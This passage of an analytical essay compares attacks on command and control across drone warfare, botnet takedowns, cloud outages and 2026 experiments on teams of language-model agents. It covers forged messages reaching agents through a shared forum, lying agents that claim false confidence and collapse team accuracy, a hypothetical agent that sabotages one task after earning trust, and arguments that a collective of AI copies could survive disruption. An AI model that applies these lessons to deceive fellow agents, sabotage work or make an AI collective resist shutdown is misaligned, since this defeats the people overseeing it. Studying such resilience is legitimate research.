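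Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In June 2026, pilots were still flying drones by hand until the final approach, according to *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026). Russia is also working towards more autonomous drones, as *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes.

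### Whether jamming defeats itself

If each round of jamming pushed more decisions down to units and machines, the next round would achieve less. Some evidence fits this prediction. A jammer that covers 300 metres does little against a drone that locked onto its target from a kilometre away. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an article on AI-guided drones, discusses dummy targets as a way to fool them. A defender who uses dummies has switched from trying to cut the drone's link to feeding it false information.

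But armies often respond to a lost link by building another one. After the Starlink cut-off, Russian units looked for satellites, relays and cables to replace it, and there is little sign that their officers gave junior leaders more freedom. Russian assault troops already moved in groups of two to five, but decisions were still centralised. Watling describes how a command post watches such a group from a drone and tells it by radio where to hide.

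The share of Russia's long-range drones that Ukraine reported as lost to jamming was still rising in late 2024, after more than two years of adaptation on both sides, so jamming has not become steadily weaker over time. Russia's guided bombs then became more accurate because of better satellite guidance, but they still depended on an outside signal.

Most of the decisions handed to machines are about steering. A human pilot still chooses the target in most cases, and a drone on its final approach doesn't need information about other drones. An assault is much harder to run without communication links, because the drones, artillery, armour and jammers all have to act at the right time. CSIS found only small experiments with swarms, in which drones would coordinate among themselves. Jamming may therefore become less useful against single drones but still disrupt operations that combine many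 units.

The published hit rates don't show how much autonomy helps drones against jamming, because they compare different crews, targets and months. A proper test would be to fly the same drones against the same jammer, with and without autonomy, and repeat the comparison after each side had adapted. Researchers can do part of this test with simulated drone teams run by language models, because they can turn the jamming on and off.

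Autonomy also makes an attack harder to stop. A VGI-9 pilot can still make small corrections after locking on, as long as the link works. But if jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't call the drone back after realizing that the target is an ambulance.

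## Takedowns of botnets and failures of services that AI agents share

A hijacked computer in a botnet keeps running its program and checking for commands after it loses its operator, much as a drone that has locked onto its target flies on after losing its pilot. Police and security companies have attacked botnets more often than any other kind of software collective, so botnet takedowns are the nearest equivalent to a combat record for attacks on software.

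An operator builds a botnet by infecting computers with malware (malicious software), often through email attachments. The infected machines, or bots, collect commands over the internet. *Statement of Leslie R. Caldwell* (2014), testimony to the US Senate by the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, lists the usual purposes of botnets, including stealing bank details, sending spam and flooding websites with junk data until they fail.

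The infected computers in a botnet are the equivalent of an army's fielded forces, but the police can't destroy them because they belong to the victims. The police have to break the command system and leave the computers running. That makes a takedown a cleaner test of attacking command alone than most wars, where the attacker bombs the army and its headquarters at around the same time.

### A central botnet and a peer-to-peer one

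Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. Several hundred servers around the world controlled the infected computers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of the servers and redirected the infected computers to their own servers.

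They also used Emotet's own update system against it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how foreign police replaced the malware on servers in their jurisdictions with their own file. Infected computers were already due to download an update, so they downloaded the police file, which cut them off from the operators. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million computers that Emotet appeared to have infected since the previous April. Like the forged order that moved the southern battalion's crossing to seven, the file came through the normal channel, and the bots had no way to detect that it was fake.

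GameOver Zeus was a peer-to-peer botnet, in which infected machines passed commands to one another. Researchers estimated that it contained 500,000 to 1 million computers, and the FBI blamed it for losses of more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against "Gameover Zeus" Botnet and "Cryptolocker" Ransomware*. Its creators had studied earlier takedowns and given it three layers of command and control. Police and companies used court orders to attack all three layers at once, a nonmilitary example of Warden's parallel attack.

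Ukrainian authorities seized and copied important servers in Kyiv and Donetsk on 7 May 2014, and police in seven countries began seizing others at the end of the month. The team expected the criminals to set up new servers quickly, so it also spent the weekend redirecting the bots to a substitute server that a US court had authorised. The operators tried to keep control with new countermeasures but lost more than 300,000 machines, according to Caldwell's *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks*.

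The Emotet and TrickBot botnets both came back. On 25 April 2021, police made Emotet uninstall itself from infected computers, which should have ended it. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that in November TrickBot began installing a new version of Emotet on machines TrickBot already controlled. Researchers who tracked Emotet thought the new network was still fairly small. Emotet had once spread TrickBot, so some of the machines used to revive Emotet may have been ones it had infected before.

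A new version of GameOver Zeus appeared on 10 July 2014, about six weeks after the takedown. Its makers had dropped the peer-to-peer design and gone back to central servers. Researchers at Dell SecureWorks (2014) took over one of the addresses it used, and 177 infected machines contacted it in 12 hours. That count could have missed some, but it is far smaller than the old network, which the defenders still controlled.

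The peer-to-peer design made the attack harder to organise but did not save the network. Neither takedown removed the people who could write the software and find new victims. Emotet's operators lost every machine but still had a business partner with machines to lend.

### Cutting control and cleaning machines

Suppression cuts the operators off from the bots, and eradication removes the malware. The GameOver Zeus takedown achieved far more suppression than eradication. In July 2014 US officials told the court that all or nearly all of the active infected computers communicated only with the substitute server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. But the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%. CRN's *DOJ* gives the counts as 200,407 on 6 June and 137,863 on 7 July.

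If the number had kept falling at that rate, it would have taken about a year to reach 1% of the June figure:

0.69¹² ≈ 0.01

The defenders would have had to keep the substitute server running all that time. In practice the last machines probably take longer, because their owners ignore warnings.

The file that police used to cut off Emotet did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed, so a company could be free of Emotet's operators and still have a ransomware gang inside its network.

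Infected machines that nobody has cleaned can be taken over by another operator. In August 2025 the arrest of a botnet's alleged operators appeared to leave up to 95,000 devices without anyone controlling them. A rival botnet called Aisuru seized more than a quarter of them and immediately used them for record-breaking attacks, according to a Google engineer quoted in Law in Action's *Overlords of the Internet*. The arrests worked as decapitation, but they also let a more aggressive operator take part of the network, because the devices would run commands from whoever gained control of them.

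### Takedowns in 2026

In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices such as routers and webcams (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* (2026) estimates that Aisuru's daily attack volume fell by about 66%. The botnet kept running on fewer, more concentrated servers. In terms of the four results, its performance got worse but the organisation survived. The 66% is based on the security company's own data on attack traffic, so it doesn't measure how many devices the operators lost.

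Months after police seized the Kimwolf botnet's servers and arrested an alleged operator, its developers released a new version intended to stop police from seizing its command channels, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. Nobody has yet attempted a takedown of the new version on the scale of the first.

On 31 August American and European authorities acted against Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that had been running since 2003. At its peak it gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). By 2026 little more than 15,000 were left.

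Each bot in the Sality botnet kept a list of hubs, the well-connected machines that passed messages around the network. The American security company CrowdStrike put false entries into these lists, and the bots lost touch with one another and with the operator. Martin's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (2026) adds that police seized web domains from which the bots could otherwise have fetched new malware. CrowdStrike left the hubs running and made the other machines unable to find them, whereas the mathematics of hub removal assumes that an attacker has to knock the hubs out.

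Having no centre does not by itself explain Sality's long life, because GameOver Zeus was also peer-to-peer and lasted less than three years. Money probably accounts for much of the difference. CrowdStrike estimated that Sality's main recent scheme, which diverted cryptocurrency payments, had earned at least $150,000. GameOver Zeus caused losses of over $100 million, and police have more reason to spend months planning an operation against a botnet that steals that much. As in the studies of armed groups, this creates a selection problem, because the botnets that survive longest may be the ones that nobody tried very hard to destroy.

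The police announced no arrests over Sality, and its operator may rebuild it. Takedowns often need repeating. In June 2026 an international operation hit StealC, a program that steals passwords, and two other malware networks (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). StealC was a target again in November (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Either it had recovered within five months or the June operation had missed part of it.

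The November operation also removed Gootloader, which had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, from more than 100 servers. That figure comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), published on the day of the announcement. Such announcements contain counts of what the police seized. The Emotet case suggests waiting at least a year before judging the outcome.

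### One fault, many services

Accidental outages have had effects similar to a takedown on AI services. Many of these services rent computers from the same few cloud companies, so one fault can stop several competing services at once.

The largest of these companies is Amazon Web Services (AWS). At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia began to return errors. InfoQ (2025) traces the failure to a hidden defect in the automated system that managed the database's entries in DNS, the internet's address book. Programs could no longer look up where the database was. Other AWS services relied on it, including the one that starts new virtual machines, so the failure spread to most of what AWS offered in the region. The messaging service Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of other sites and apps went down, according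 to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) shows that the database errors lasted less than three hours, but the whole disruption lasted more than 14. Engineers had repaired the part that failed first by 2:40 a.m., but the services around it still had problems until the afternoon. A defender who estimated the recovery time from the time it takes to replace a hub would have underestimated it by a factor of about five.

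Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up traffic between websites and their visitors, had an outage on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare reported that a change to a database's permissions had doubled the size of a file it regularly sent to machines across its network. The file exceeded a limit in the software that read it, and the software crashed. Users had trouble reaching X, ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic had built separate models on separate systems, but both routed user traffic through Cloudflare. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

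Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and then failing again. They had full access to their own systems, but an AI agent cut off from its team would not have that kind of access.

Both outages are good evidence of how far a common-mode failure can spread, but they are a poor guide to how long a deliberate one would last, because nobody was trying to stop the repairs. They also revealed little about coordination among agents, since a user who can't open ChatGPT has lost a tool rather than a member of a team.

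### Moltbook

In January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and comment while people watch. The agents ran on many people's computers, but they all used one website with one database.

Within days the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and change that database. The database exposed about 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for the agents' accounts, as well as private messages between agents and about 35,000 email addresses. Anyone with a token could have posted as the agent it belonged to. An intruder could also have rewritten existing posts, so that every agent reading the forum received false messages from accounts it had dealt with before. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz.

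Through the shared site, an attacker could have reached 1.5 million agents without breaking into each one, much as Emotet's update system let the police reach 1.6 million computers through a limited number of servers. Unlike Emotet's bots, the agents could have read a forged post and decided to ignore it. Wiz reported the flaw but did not test how the agents would respond, so it is unknown how many would have been fooled.

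The number of agents on Moltbook is doubtful. Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 accounts each, and the site had no reliable way to check that an account belonged to an AI. The agents also worked for different owners and had no common aim, so Moltbook was a meeting place rather than an AI collective. Shutting it down would have ended the agents' conversations there, but they could have continued their other work for their owners.

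### What bots cannot do

The computers that contacted the substitute server in June 2014 had been cut off from their operators a week earlier, and none could detect that anything was wrong. GameOver Zeus had some defences written into its code, but once the takedown team had defeated these, only its operators could devise a new response. Cutting off the operators was therefore enough to leave the whole network idle.

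An AI agent that loses its coordinator can still reason about the loss. It might notice that new orders don't fit its original aim, look for another agent through a different channel, or start the next task without being told. A takedown that depends on members waiting for instructions would probably work less well against such agents.

Agents have weaknesses that bots lack, however. A bot is a small program that can run on a webcam, while an agent built on a large model usually needs a connection to servers full of specialised chips. Bots also need little coordination, since one infected computer can steal passwords without input from the others. Agents that share a project have to divide the work, and if they lose contact, their new plans may conflict.

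## Experiments that disrupt teams of people and of AI agents

In 1951 the psychologist Harold Leavitt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an experiment that restricted who could communicate with whom in groups of five people. They could communicate only by written notes. Each person had a card with five symbols, and everyone had to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards. In the "wheel" pattern, four people could write only to the fifth, while in the "circle" each person could write to two neighbours.

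The wheel groups made fewer errors and needed fewer notes, because the person in the middle collected the information and sent out the answer. The circle groups struggled to settle on a routine, although their members enjoyed the task more. Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon ran a similar experiment in 1955 and concluded that the links mainly affected how hard it was for a group to organise itself. Groups in which everybody could write to everybody worked about as fast as the wheel once they had an efficient routine. If that holds more widely, most of the delay after a team loses its hub may come from working out a new routine.

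The US Defense Department later sponsored ELICIT, an online game in which 17 players share 68 facts to work out the details of a fictional terrorist attack. In the hierarchical version, players belong to four teams with leaders and one overall coordinator. In the "edge" version, anyone can share with anyone. Edge groups often solved the puzzle faster, but the early studies involved few groups. In *The Agility Advantage* (2011), David Alberts, who directed the Pentagon's research programme on command and control, described runs with degraded communications in which software agents replaced the human players. Edge organisations coped with a wider range of conditions, but the results partly reflect the rules that programmers gave the agents.

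Language models make such experiments much cheaper. With a team of models, unlike in a war, a researcher can run the same task twice, drop one message the second time and compare the outcomes.

### A second route for the evidence

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison across more than 29,000 runs of small AI teams. The 100 tasks included using shopping sites, repairing software and doing office work. In most runs, the researchers dropped, delayed, shortened or altered a message between agents, or replaced it with an old one.

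The experiment compared three team layouts. In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor instructs the worker and judges the evidence. The flat team is the sequential team with a second route that carries the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent. When messages went wrong, the flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time, the sequential teams 3.3% and the hierarchical teams 3.2%.

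The "flat" team had the same chain of jobs as the sequential team, so it was not a team of equals. The result is therefore good evidence that spare links help, but very little evidence on whether a team needs a boss.

The second route helped only if the worker had already produced the evidence. It raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when the evidence message never reached the verifier, and by about 42 points when the message arrived with altered content. When the fault was earlier, in the worker's instructions or in the data returned by a website, the gain was below one point because both routes had the same gap. Five of the six faults in the main comparison affected the evidence message, so the 53% figure depends heavily on the choice of faults. The flat team would have done much worse if more of the faults had been lost instructions.

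A team can also recover from losing data if the worker can still get more. In 110 runs on a shop's administration pages, sequential and hierarchical teams lost data on its way back to the worker. Another table of data arrived later in 82 of those runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The 28 runs in which no other table arrived all failed. When the same teams lost the evidence message instead, the worker had already finished browsing, and every run failed.

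Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, and 20.7% of them were silent, meaning the team carried on as normal and then delivered a bad result. No failure was silent when the evidence message went missing altogether, because the next agent had nothing to work on. But when only part of the message arrived, 76.2% of the failures were silent, because what remained still looked like a proper message. In one run, the verifier approved the remaining evidence even though three required pieces had disappeared.

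The team in that run still gave the right answer, but the researchers counted the run as a failure because the answer lacked the required evidence. The very low success rates therefore partly reflect missing evidence rather than wrong answers.

Changing the language model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. Even a better model cannot use evidence it never receives. But none of the three models was among the strongest of 2026, and the layouts set who could write to whom. A stronger agent that could ask the worker to repeat itself might have recovered more often.

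Zhou and colleagues also tested protections that resend lost requests, check whether evidence is complete and fetch it again if it is not. They then spread the fault to more of the team's messages. These are the numbers of successful runs, out of 18, with the protections in place:

| Messages the fault affected | Sequential team | Flat team |
|---|---|---|
| The first evidence message | 18 | 18 |
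| That message and the attempts to replace it | 0 | 18 |
| Every route for the evidence | 0 | 0 |

Accidents seldom hit every route at once, but an attacker who knew the routes would try to. The same protection could therefore do very well in a reliability test and fail completely against such an attack.

### A commander, an auction and independent agents

None of those layouts let the agents decide among themselves who does what. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) compared ways of making that decision in 900 episodes of a simulated game, each lasting up to 40 seconds. Four defenders try to catch two or four intruders before any of them enters a protected area. Each defender and intruder runs on its own copy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap language model.

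In the commander team, one defender's model assigns every defender a task each second. In the auction team, the defenders score the possible tasks and exchange bids until each task has only one taker. Independent defenders compute the same kind of score, but each takes its highest-scoring task without bidding.

When all the defenders reported honestly, intruders got past the commander team in 32% of episodes, the auction team in 15% and the independent team in 29%. The 17-point gap between the commander and auction teams is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 9 to 24 points), but the 3-point gap between the commander and independent teams could easily be.

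Ullah and colleagues also disturbed the radio network. In one condition, an average of 30% of messages failed, in bursts. In another, the radios had too short a range for distant defenders to communicate without relays. In a third, one defender gave a false position for an intruder. The table shows the change in the breach rate compared with a perfect network, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

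| Disturbance | Commander | Auction | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts of lost messages | +10 (−6 to +26) | 0 (−15 to +15) | +8 (−6 to +23) |
| Short radio range | +18 (+1 to +36) | −2 (−13 to +10) | +12 (−3 to +26) |
| False reports | +12 (−4 to +27) | +5 (−6 to +16) | +3 (−14 to +21) |

Eight of the nine intervals include zero. The exception is the commander team with short radios, where only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. This fits the idea that a commander depends most on working links, but the evidence on bursts and false reports is weak. Scattered losses at the same average rate changed no team's result by more than two points, presumably because the defenders exchanged messages ten times a second, so another message soon followed a lost one.

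Broken links explain only part of the commander team's poor record. Even on a perfect network, intruders got through in 25% of its episodes. The commander assigned the task of searching for intruders only 16 times out of 39,077. Until they first saw an intruder, defenders in the other two teams spent about half their time searching.

The other teams had help with searching, because their scores came from a formula that rewarded it, which the researchers had designed and adjusted in trial situations. The commander's model had to choose to search without that help. When the researchers let the cheap model reset the formula's weights, the auction team's breach rate rose from 15% to 53%. The comparison is therefore partly between a weak model and a good formula, so the auction does not explain all of the difference.

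A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did better as commander. On a perfect network, intruders got through in 8 of 60 episodes with GPT-6.1 Sol in charge and 15 of 60 with the cheap model, a difference that could be chance. With false reports, they got through in 4 of 60 and 22 of 60, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Even with false reports, intruders got past the stronger commander about half as often as they got past the auction team, on average, without false reports.

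This is consistent with the finding that changing the model barely helped against lost messages. The commander had information and needed to use it well, whereas the agents in the other study lacked information. Ullah and colleagues did not test the stronger commander with short-range radios, where even a good order may not arrive. They also paused the simulation while a model was thinking. GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 5.7 seconds to make a decision that the game required every second, so it would have lost some of its advantage in real time.

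### Copies that choose the same task

Armies rely on command by intent to keep units' choices compatible when communication links fail. Copies of one AI model might seem to have an advantage here, since they share training and are likely to reason in similar ways.

The independent defenders were copies of one model and had no way to settle who would take which task. On the perfect network, two or more of them were doing the same task in 68% of the once-a-second checks. This never happened in the auction team's 2,035 checks. While several independent defenders chased one intruder, other intruders went unpursued. Under honest reporting, each known intruder had no pursuer 42% of the time with the independent team, compared with 13% with the auction team.

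The copies made matching choices, but the task required different ones. Matching choices suited the earlier canal example, where both battalions needed to go to the same bridge. A defence against four intruders needs some defender to pick the second-most-urgent intruder, but when all the copies reason identically, none has a reason to pick it while the others pick the most urgent. A rule could give them different targets, for example by numbering the defenders and assigning the nearest intruder to number one, provided they all see the same intruders.

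The 68% figure is also weaker evidence that the copies think alike than it might seem. The defenders still shared their sightings, and the formula gave any known intruder a high score, so their choices would often have matched even if the models' own judgments had differed. When short radio range reduced the sharing, the overlap fell to 48%, so shared information probably caused a good part of the matching. A cleaner experiment would describe one situation to separate copies, with no formula and no messages, and ask them to pick the same place in some trials and different places in others.

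### Members that fail

Messages can arrive perfectly and still be useless if the sender is broken. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied teams whose members discuss a question for several rounds and then vote. In each round, every agent has a probability *p* of giving a random answer. If *F(p)* is the team's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

R = (1/F(0)) × the area under F(p) from p = 0 to p = 1

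A team that kept its full accuracy at every error rate would score 1. The researchers measure accuracy at six error rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and estimate the area from those.

Dividing by the accuracy without faults, F(0), has an odd consequence. Take two invented teams with these accuracies:

| Error rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
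| Team A | 80% | 76% | 70% | 55% | 35% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Team B | 60% | 58% | 55% | 48% | 35% | 10% | 0.77 |

Team B is more resilient by this measure, although it is never more accurate than Team A. The measure is useful for finding out how much accuracy a team loses, but a buyer who wants right answers also needs to know how accurate the team was before the disruption.

In tests on 30 random networks, teams kept far more of their accuracy than a single agent did, and resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. The layout of the links also affected resilience. With ten agents and ten links, the automated design method in *ResMAS* gave every agent the same number of links, while a rival method connected several agents to one hub and left others isolated. The *ResMAS* method also rewrote each agent's instructions to warn it about misleading answers from its neighbours. On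 hard maths problems, its teams scored 0.81 to 0.86 for resilience, 0.007 to 0.047 above the best alternative.

Random answers are easy to outvote because broken agents rarely give the same wrong answer. The agents also failed independently of one another, so the tests did not cover failures with a shared cause, against which extra copies would help much less.

A subtler fault is an agent that keeps replying promptly but starts doing its job badly. In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) created this fault by secretly replacing the model behind two of a team's six agents with a much weaker one. They compared several ways of organising the team on reasoning, maths and general knowledge questions.

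| How the team worked | Accuracy before | Accuracy after two agents got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues review all work and exclude weak members | 83.1% | 83.9% |
| Several plans in parallel, then a vote | 82.7% | 80.7% |
| Work goes to members with a good reputation | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Members pass work on according to past results | 72.9% | 55.7% |
| A central manager handles every task | 78.7% | 42.4% |

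The central team did worst because one of the two weakened agents was its manager, and the design gave the team no way to replace it. That makes this a harsh test of central control. But the team that passed work on according to past results still lost 17 points, even though it had no manager.

The reviewing team, which used the MeshHeal method, did better because its members checked one another's work. A neighbouring agent with the right skills scored each contribution. If the score was low, two reviewers discussed the work and could replace it before anyone used it. The team also kept the scores, and if an agent kept scoring well below its peers on similar tasks, its neighbours stopped sending it work. They occasionally gave an excluded agent a test task so that it could return if it had recovered.

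In a longer run of 630 maths problems, the team took an average of 8 tasks to exclude one weakened agent and 12 to exclude the other. After the researchers restored the two agents, the team took about 45 tasks to fully trust each of them again. Reviewing also uses many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The team used about 51,000 per task, compared with 15,000 for the central team.

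The weakened agents did bad work all the time, which made them fairly easy to identify. Chen and colleagues did not test an agent that works well for weeks and then sabotages one important task. Such an agent would have an excellent score until the sabotage.

### Members that lie

In late 2025, Zheng, Chen and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that teams of seven AI agents could reach correct answers with six malicious members. This seemed to exceed the classical bound, which allows a group of seven to withstand only two liars.

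In their method, each agent gives an answer and a confidence level. Agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours, and the team picks the answer with the highest average confidence. In the most successful version, a separate program estimates each agent's confidence from its model's internal activity. When every agent was linked to every other, the other six adopted the answer of the one agent that was right every time.

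However, the "malicious" agents were not trying to deceive anyone. They were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering the questions normally. The researchers used ten questions per task, which they had picked because stronger models tended to get them right and weaker ones tended to get them wrong. Even so, in the first maths test the seven agents had an average accuracy of at least 62.9% before they discussed anything. If the one good agent was always right, the average accuracy of the six "malicious" ones was

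(7 × 0.629 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.57

so they gave the right answer more than half of the time. The classical bound has to hold against deliberate liars, so this experiment does not test it.

The experiment is more informative about the effect of an agent's position. In a star-shaped team of one good model and six weak ones answering safety questions, the agents' final accuracy was 94% when the good model was at the hub and 34% when a weak one was.

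In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the confidence method on a group in which one member lied about its confidence. Seven agents worked on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition. Four used a stronger model and two used a weaker one. The seventh passed on answers from a weak model and claimed to be completely sure of them.

Under the confidence method, the team's accuracy fell to 0%, although the four stronger agents had been right 74% to 78% of the time before the discussion. In a second test, the four honest agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and each solved every problem when working alone. After discussion with three lying agents, they were right 10% of the time.

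The two studies are compatible. A rule that spreads the most confident answer works well if agents report their confidence honestly and the more confident ones are more often right, but it spreads lies if a liar can claim any confidence it likes. "Tolerance" in the first study therefore means that one good answer can win over weaker but honest colleagues, which should not reassure anyone who expects an attack. The version that reads a model's internal activity might resist this particular lie, but it requires access to every member's model internals, and an impostor running on its own computer has no reason to allow that.

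Lee and colleagues propose that each agent score its neighbours' answers itself, discard up to three that score lower than its own, and reconsider its answer using the rest. With this method, the team got 77% to 83% of the AIME problems right despite the liar. With GPT-5.6 Sol and three liars, the team got 93% right.

This method works only if the receiving agents can recognise a good answer. Maths suits it because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. An agent that is confidently wrong may give a correct neighbour a low score and discard its answer, and copies of one model may all approve the same plausible mistake. The tests covered only teams of seven and nine and one kind of lie. The lying agents did not argue for their answers or tell different things to different agents.

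### What it costs to have no coordinator

A team without a coordinator has no central member for an attacker to remove, but its members have to spend time coordinating even when nobody attacks. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured this overhead in teams of up to five agents. The agents in each team were copies of the same model, and they had 20 small programming jobs to do, some of which could start only after others had finished.

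The structure of the work limits how much a team can gain. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel and there are *s* agents, Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speedup as

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work can be done in parallel, and at most 1.2 times as fast when only 20% can, however well they cooperate.

The researchers assigned the jobs in advance in half of the experiment, and in the other half the agents chose their own jobs and discussed them by message. Teams with assigned jobs had a median speedup of 1.36 over a single agent. Self-organised teams had a median of 0.88, so a typical one was slower than a single agent. Their code also failed a median of 19 tests during the work, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs.

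The self-organised agents got in one another's way. Two would write to the same file at once and one would erase the other's work, or one agent would rewrite a file that another had finished. Some started jobs that depended on code no agent had written yet. In many rounds, agents exchanged messages without completing anything, and the number of messages rose with the size of the team. These agents could communicate freely, so messages alone do not stop copies from choosing the same job. The defenders' auction worked better because it had a fixed procedure for settling competing claims.

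The one advantage of self-organised teams was that a slow member delayed them less. In a typical round, their slowest agent finished 1.4 seconds after the average one, compared with 2.6 seconds in teams with assigned jobs, because a quick agent could take on whatever work was left. This flexibility might also help a team that loses a member, but Mieczkowski and colleagues did not remove any agents to test this.

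The comparison favours central control in one respect, because the researchers gave the teams with assigned jobs a good division of labour at the start. A real coordinator takes time to make a plan and can make a bad one. These teams also had no coordinator for an attacker to remove once work had begun, since each agent already had its list. They were more like the two battalions with orders to cross at five than a team that depends on a leader throughout.

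One compromise is to centralise some decisions and leave the rest to the members. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 settings, from full central control to none, with five agents and no deliberate faults. In five of six test conditions, at least one mixed setting was more accurate on average than both extremes.

Mixtures came out best five times out of six, but this is not evidence for mixed control, because 13 of the 15 settings were mixed. If all the settings were equally good and only luck separated them, a mixture would come out best about 5.2 times out of six. Mixed control may still be a good idea, and Peng and colleagues found that the best setting varied with the task.

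### From seven agents to a thousand

Most of these teams had fewer than ten members and worked on tasks that took seconds or minutes. Anthropic's November 2026 team had 1,000 agents and ran for more than a day. Probably only some of the findings will carry over to teams of that size.

Small experiments are most useful for refuting general claims. If one liar in seven can bring a confidence-based team down to 0%, then stated confidence is not a safe basis for trust, and adding members does not fix a rule that relies on it. The reason spare routes help should also hold at any size, because it depends only on whether good information can still reach the agent that needs it.

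The percentages are much less likely to apply elsewhere. The 32% breach rate was measured with four defenders, one cheap model and one game. A bigger team has more spare members, but it also has more pairs of agents that can clash. A coordinator with 999 helpers also has far more to keep track of than one with three.

Chen and colleagues tested larger networks, with up to 576 agents, a third of them weakened. Their method excluded every weakened agent and kept accuracy at about 81%, even when the network had less than 1% of the possible links. This is encouraging for detecting bad members. But each question needed only two complementary skills, so a few agents could answer it, and the network never had to keep hundreds of agents to one plan.

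A test's duration may matter more than its size. A team that answers separate questions starts afresh each time, so a mistake on one question does little harm to the next. On a long project, a false estimate can stay in the shared record for days and mislead everyone who reads it. But a long project also gives the team more time to notice and repair the damage, so short tests could make AI teams look either more fragile or more robust than they are.

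The short tests also left out any struggle over who takes charge. In the defence game, a defender that caught an intruder dropped out, and if it was the commander, the next defender on a fixed list took over immediately. The software applied this rule automatically, so the agents never had to notice the loss, choose a successor or persuade the others to obey. In the team with the weakened manager, no other agent could take over. None of these experiments removed the lead agent halfway through a long job and left the rest to reorganise themselves.

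## Could disruption break a decentralised AI collective?

Armies spend years training officers to take over from one another and to interpret orders the same way. A developer can copy an AI model far faster, and each copy starts with all the abilities of the original. Long before anyone ran teams of AI agents, some writers argued that a collective of copies would be unusually hard to break up.

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) discusses emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. All copies of a saved emulation start with the same motives and loyalties, so its owners could test some copies thoroughly before trusting the rest. Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of copies that would sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. He imagined a war in which such a group destroys its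 enemy in a surprise attack but loses 90% of its members to retaliation. This would be a disaster for a human society, but the superorganism could replace its losses as it built new hardware. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent software in general.

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala wrote that copying a digital mind requires only the hardware to run the copy. People in large groups tend to leave the work to others out of self-interest, even when they all want the result. Designers could build minds without that self-interest, so their copies would not need anyone to enforce cooperation. Sotala also expected copies to misunderstand each other less than people do, since they would attach the same concepts to the same words.

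As a defence against attacks on command and control, the argument has four premises. Each route of attack puts pressure on a different one.

| Premise | Route of attack that exploits its weakness |
|---|---|
| Any copy can replace a lost coordinator | Removing the coordinator |
| Copies with the same dispositions keep making compatible choices when they lose contact | Cutting the links |
| Every copy can receive exactly the same intent | Corrupting the messages |
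| New copies can quickly replace lost ones | Destroying what the system runs on |

Today's AI agents differ from Shulman's emulations, whose saved copies include the person's memories. A language model's abilities and dispositions are in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. What an agent has learned about its current job is in its files and the text it is working from, so copying the weights alone produces a capable agent that knows nothing about the job.

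### Replacing a lost coordinator

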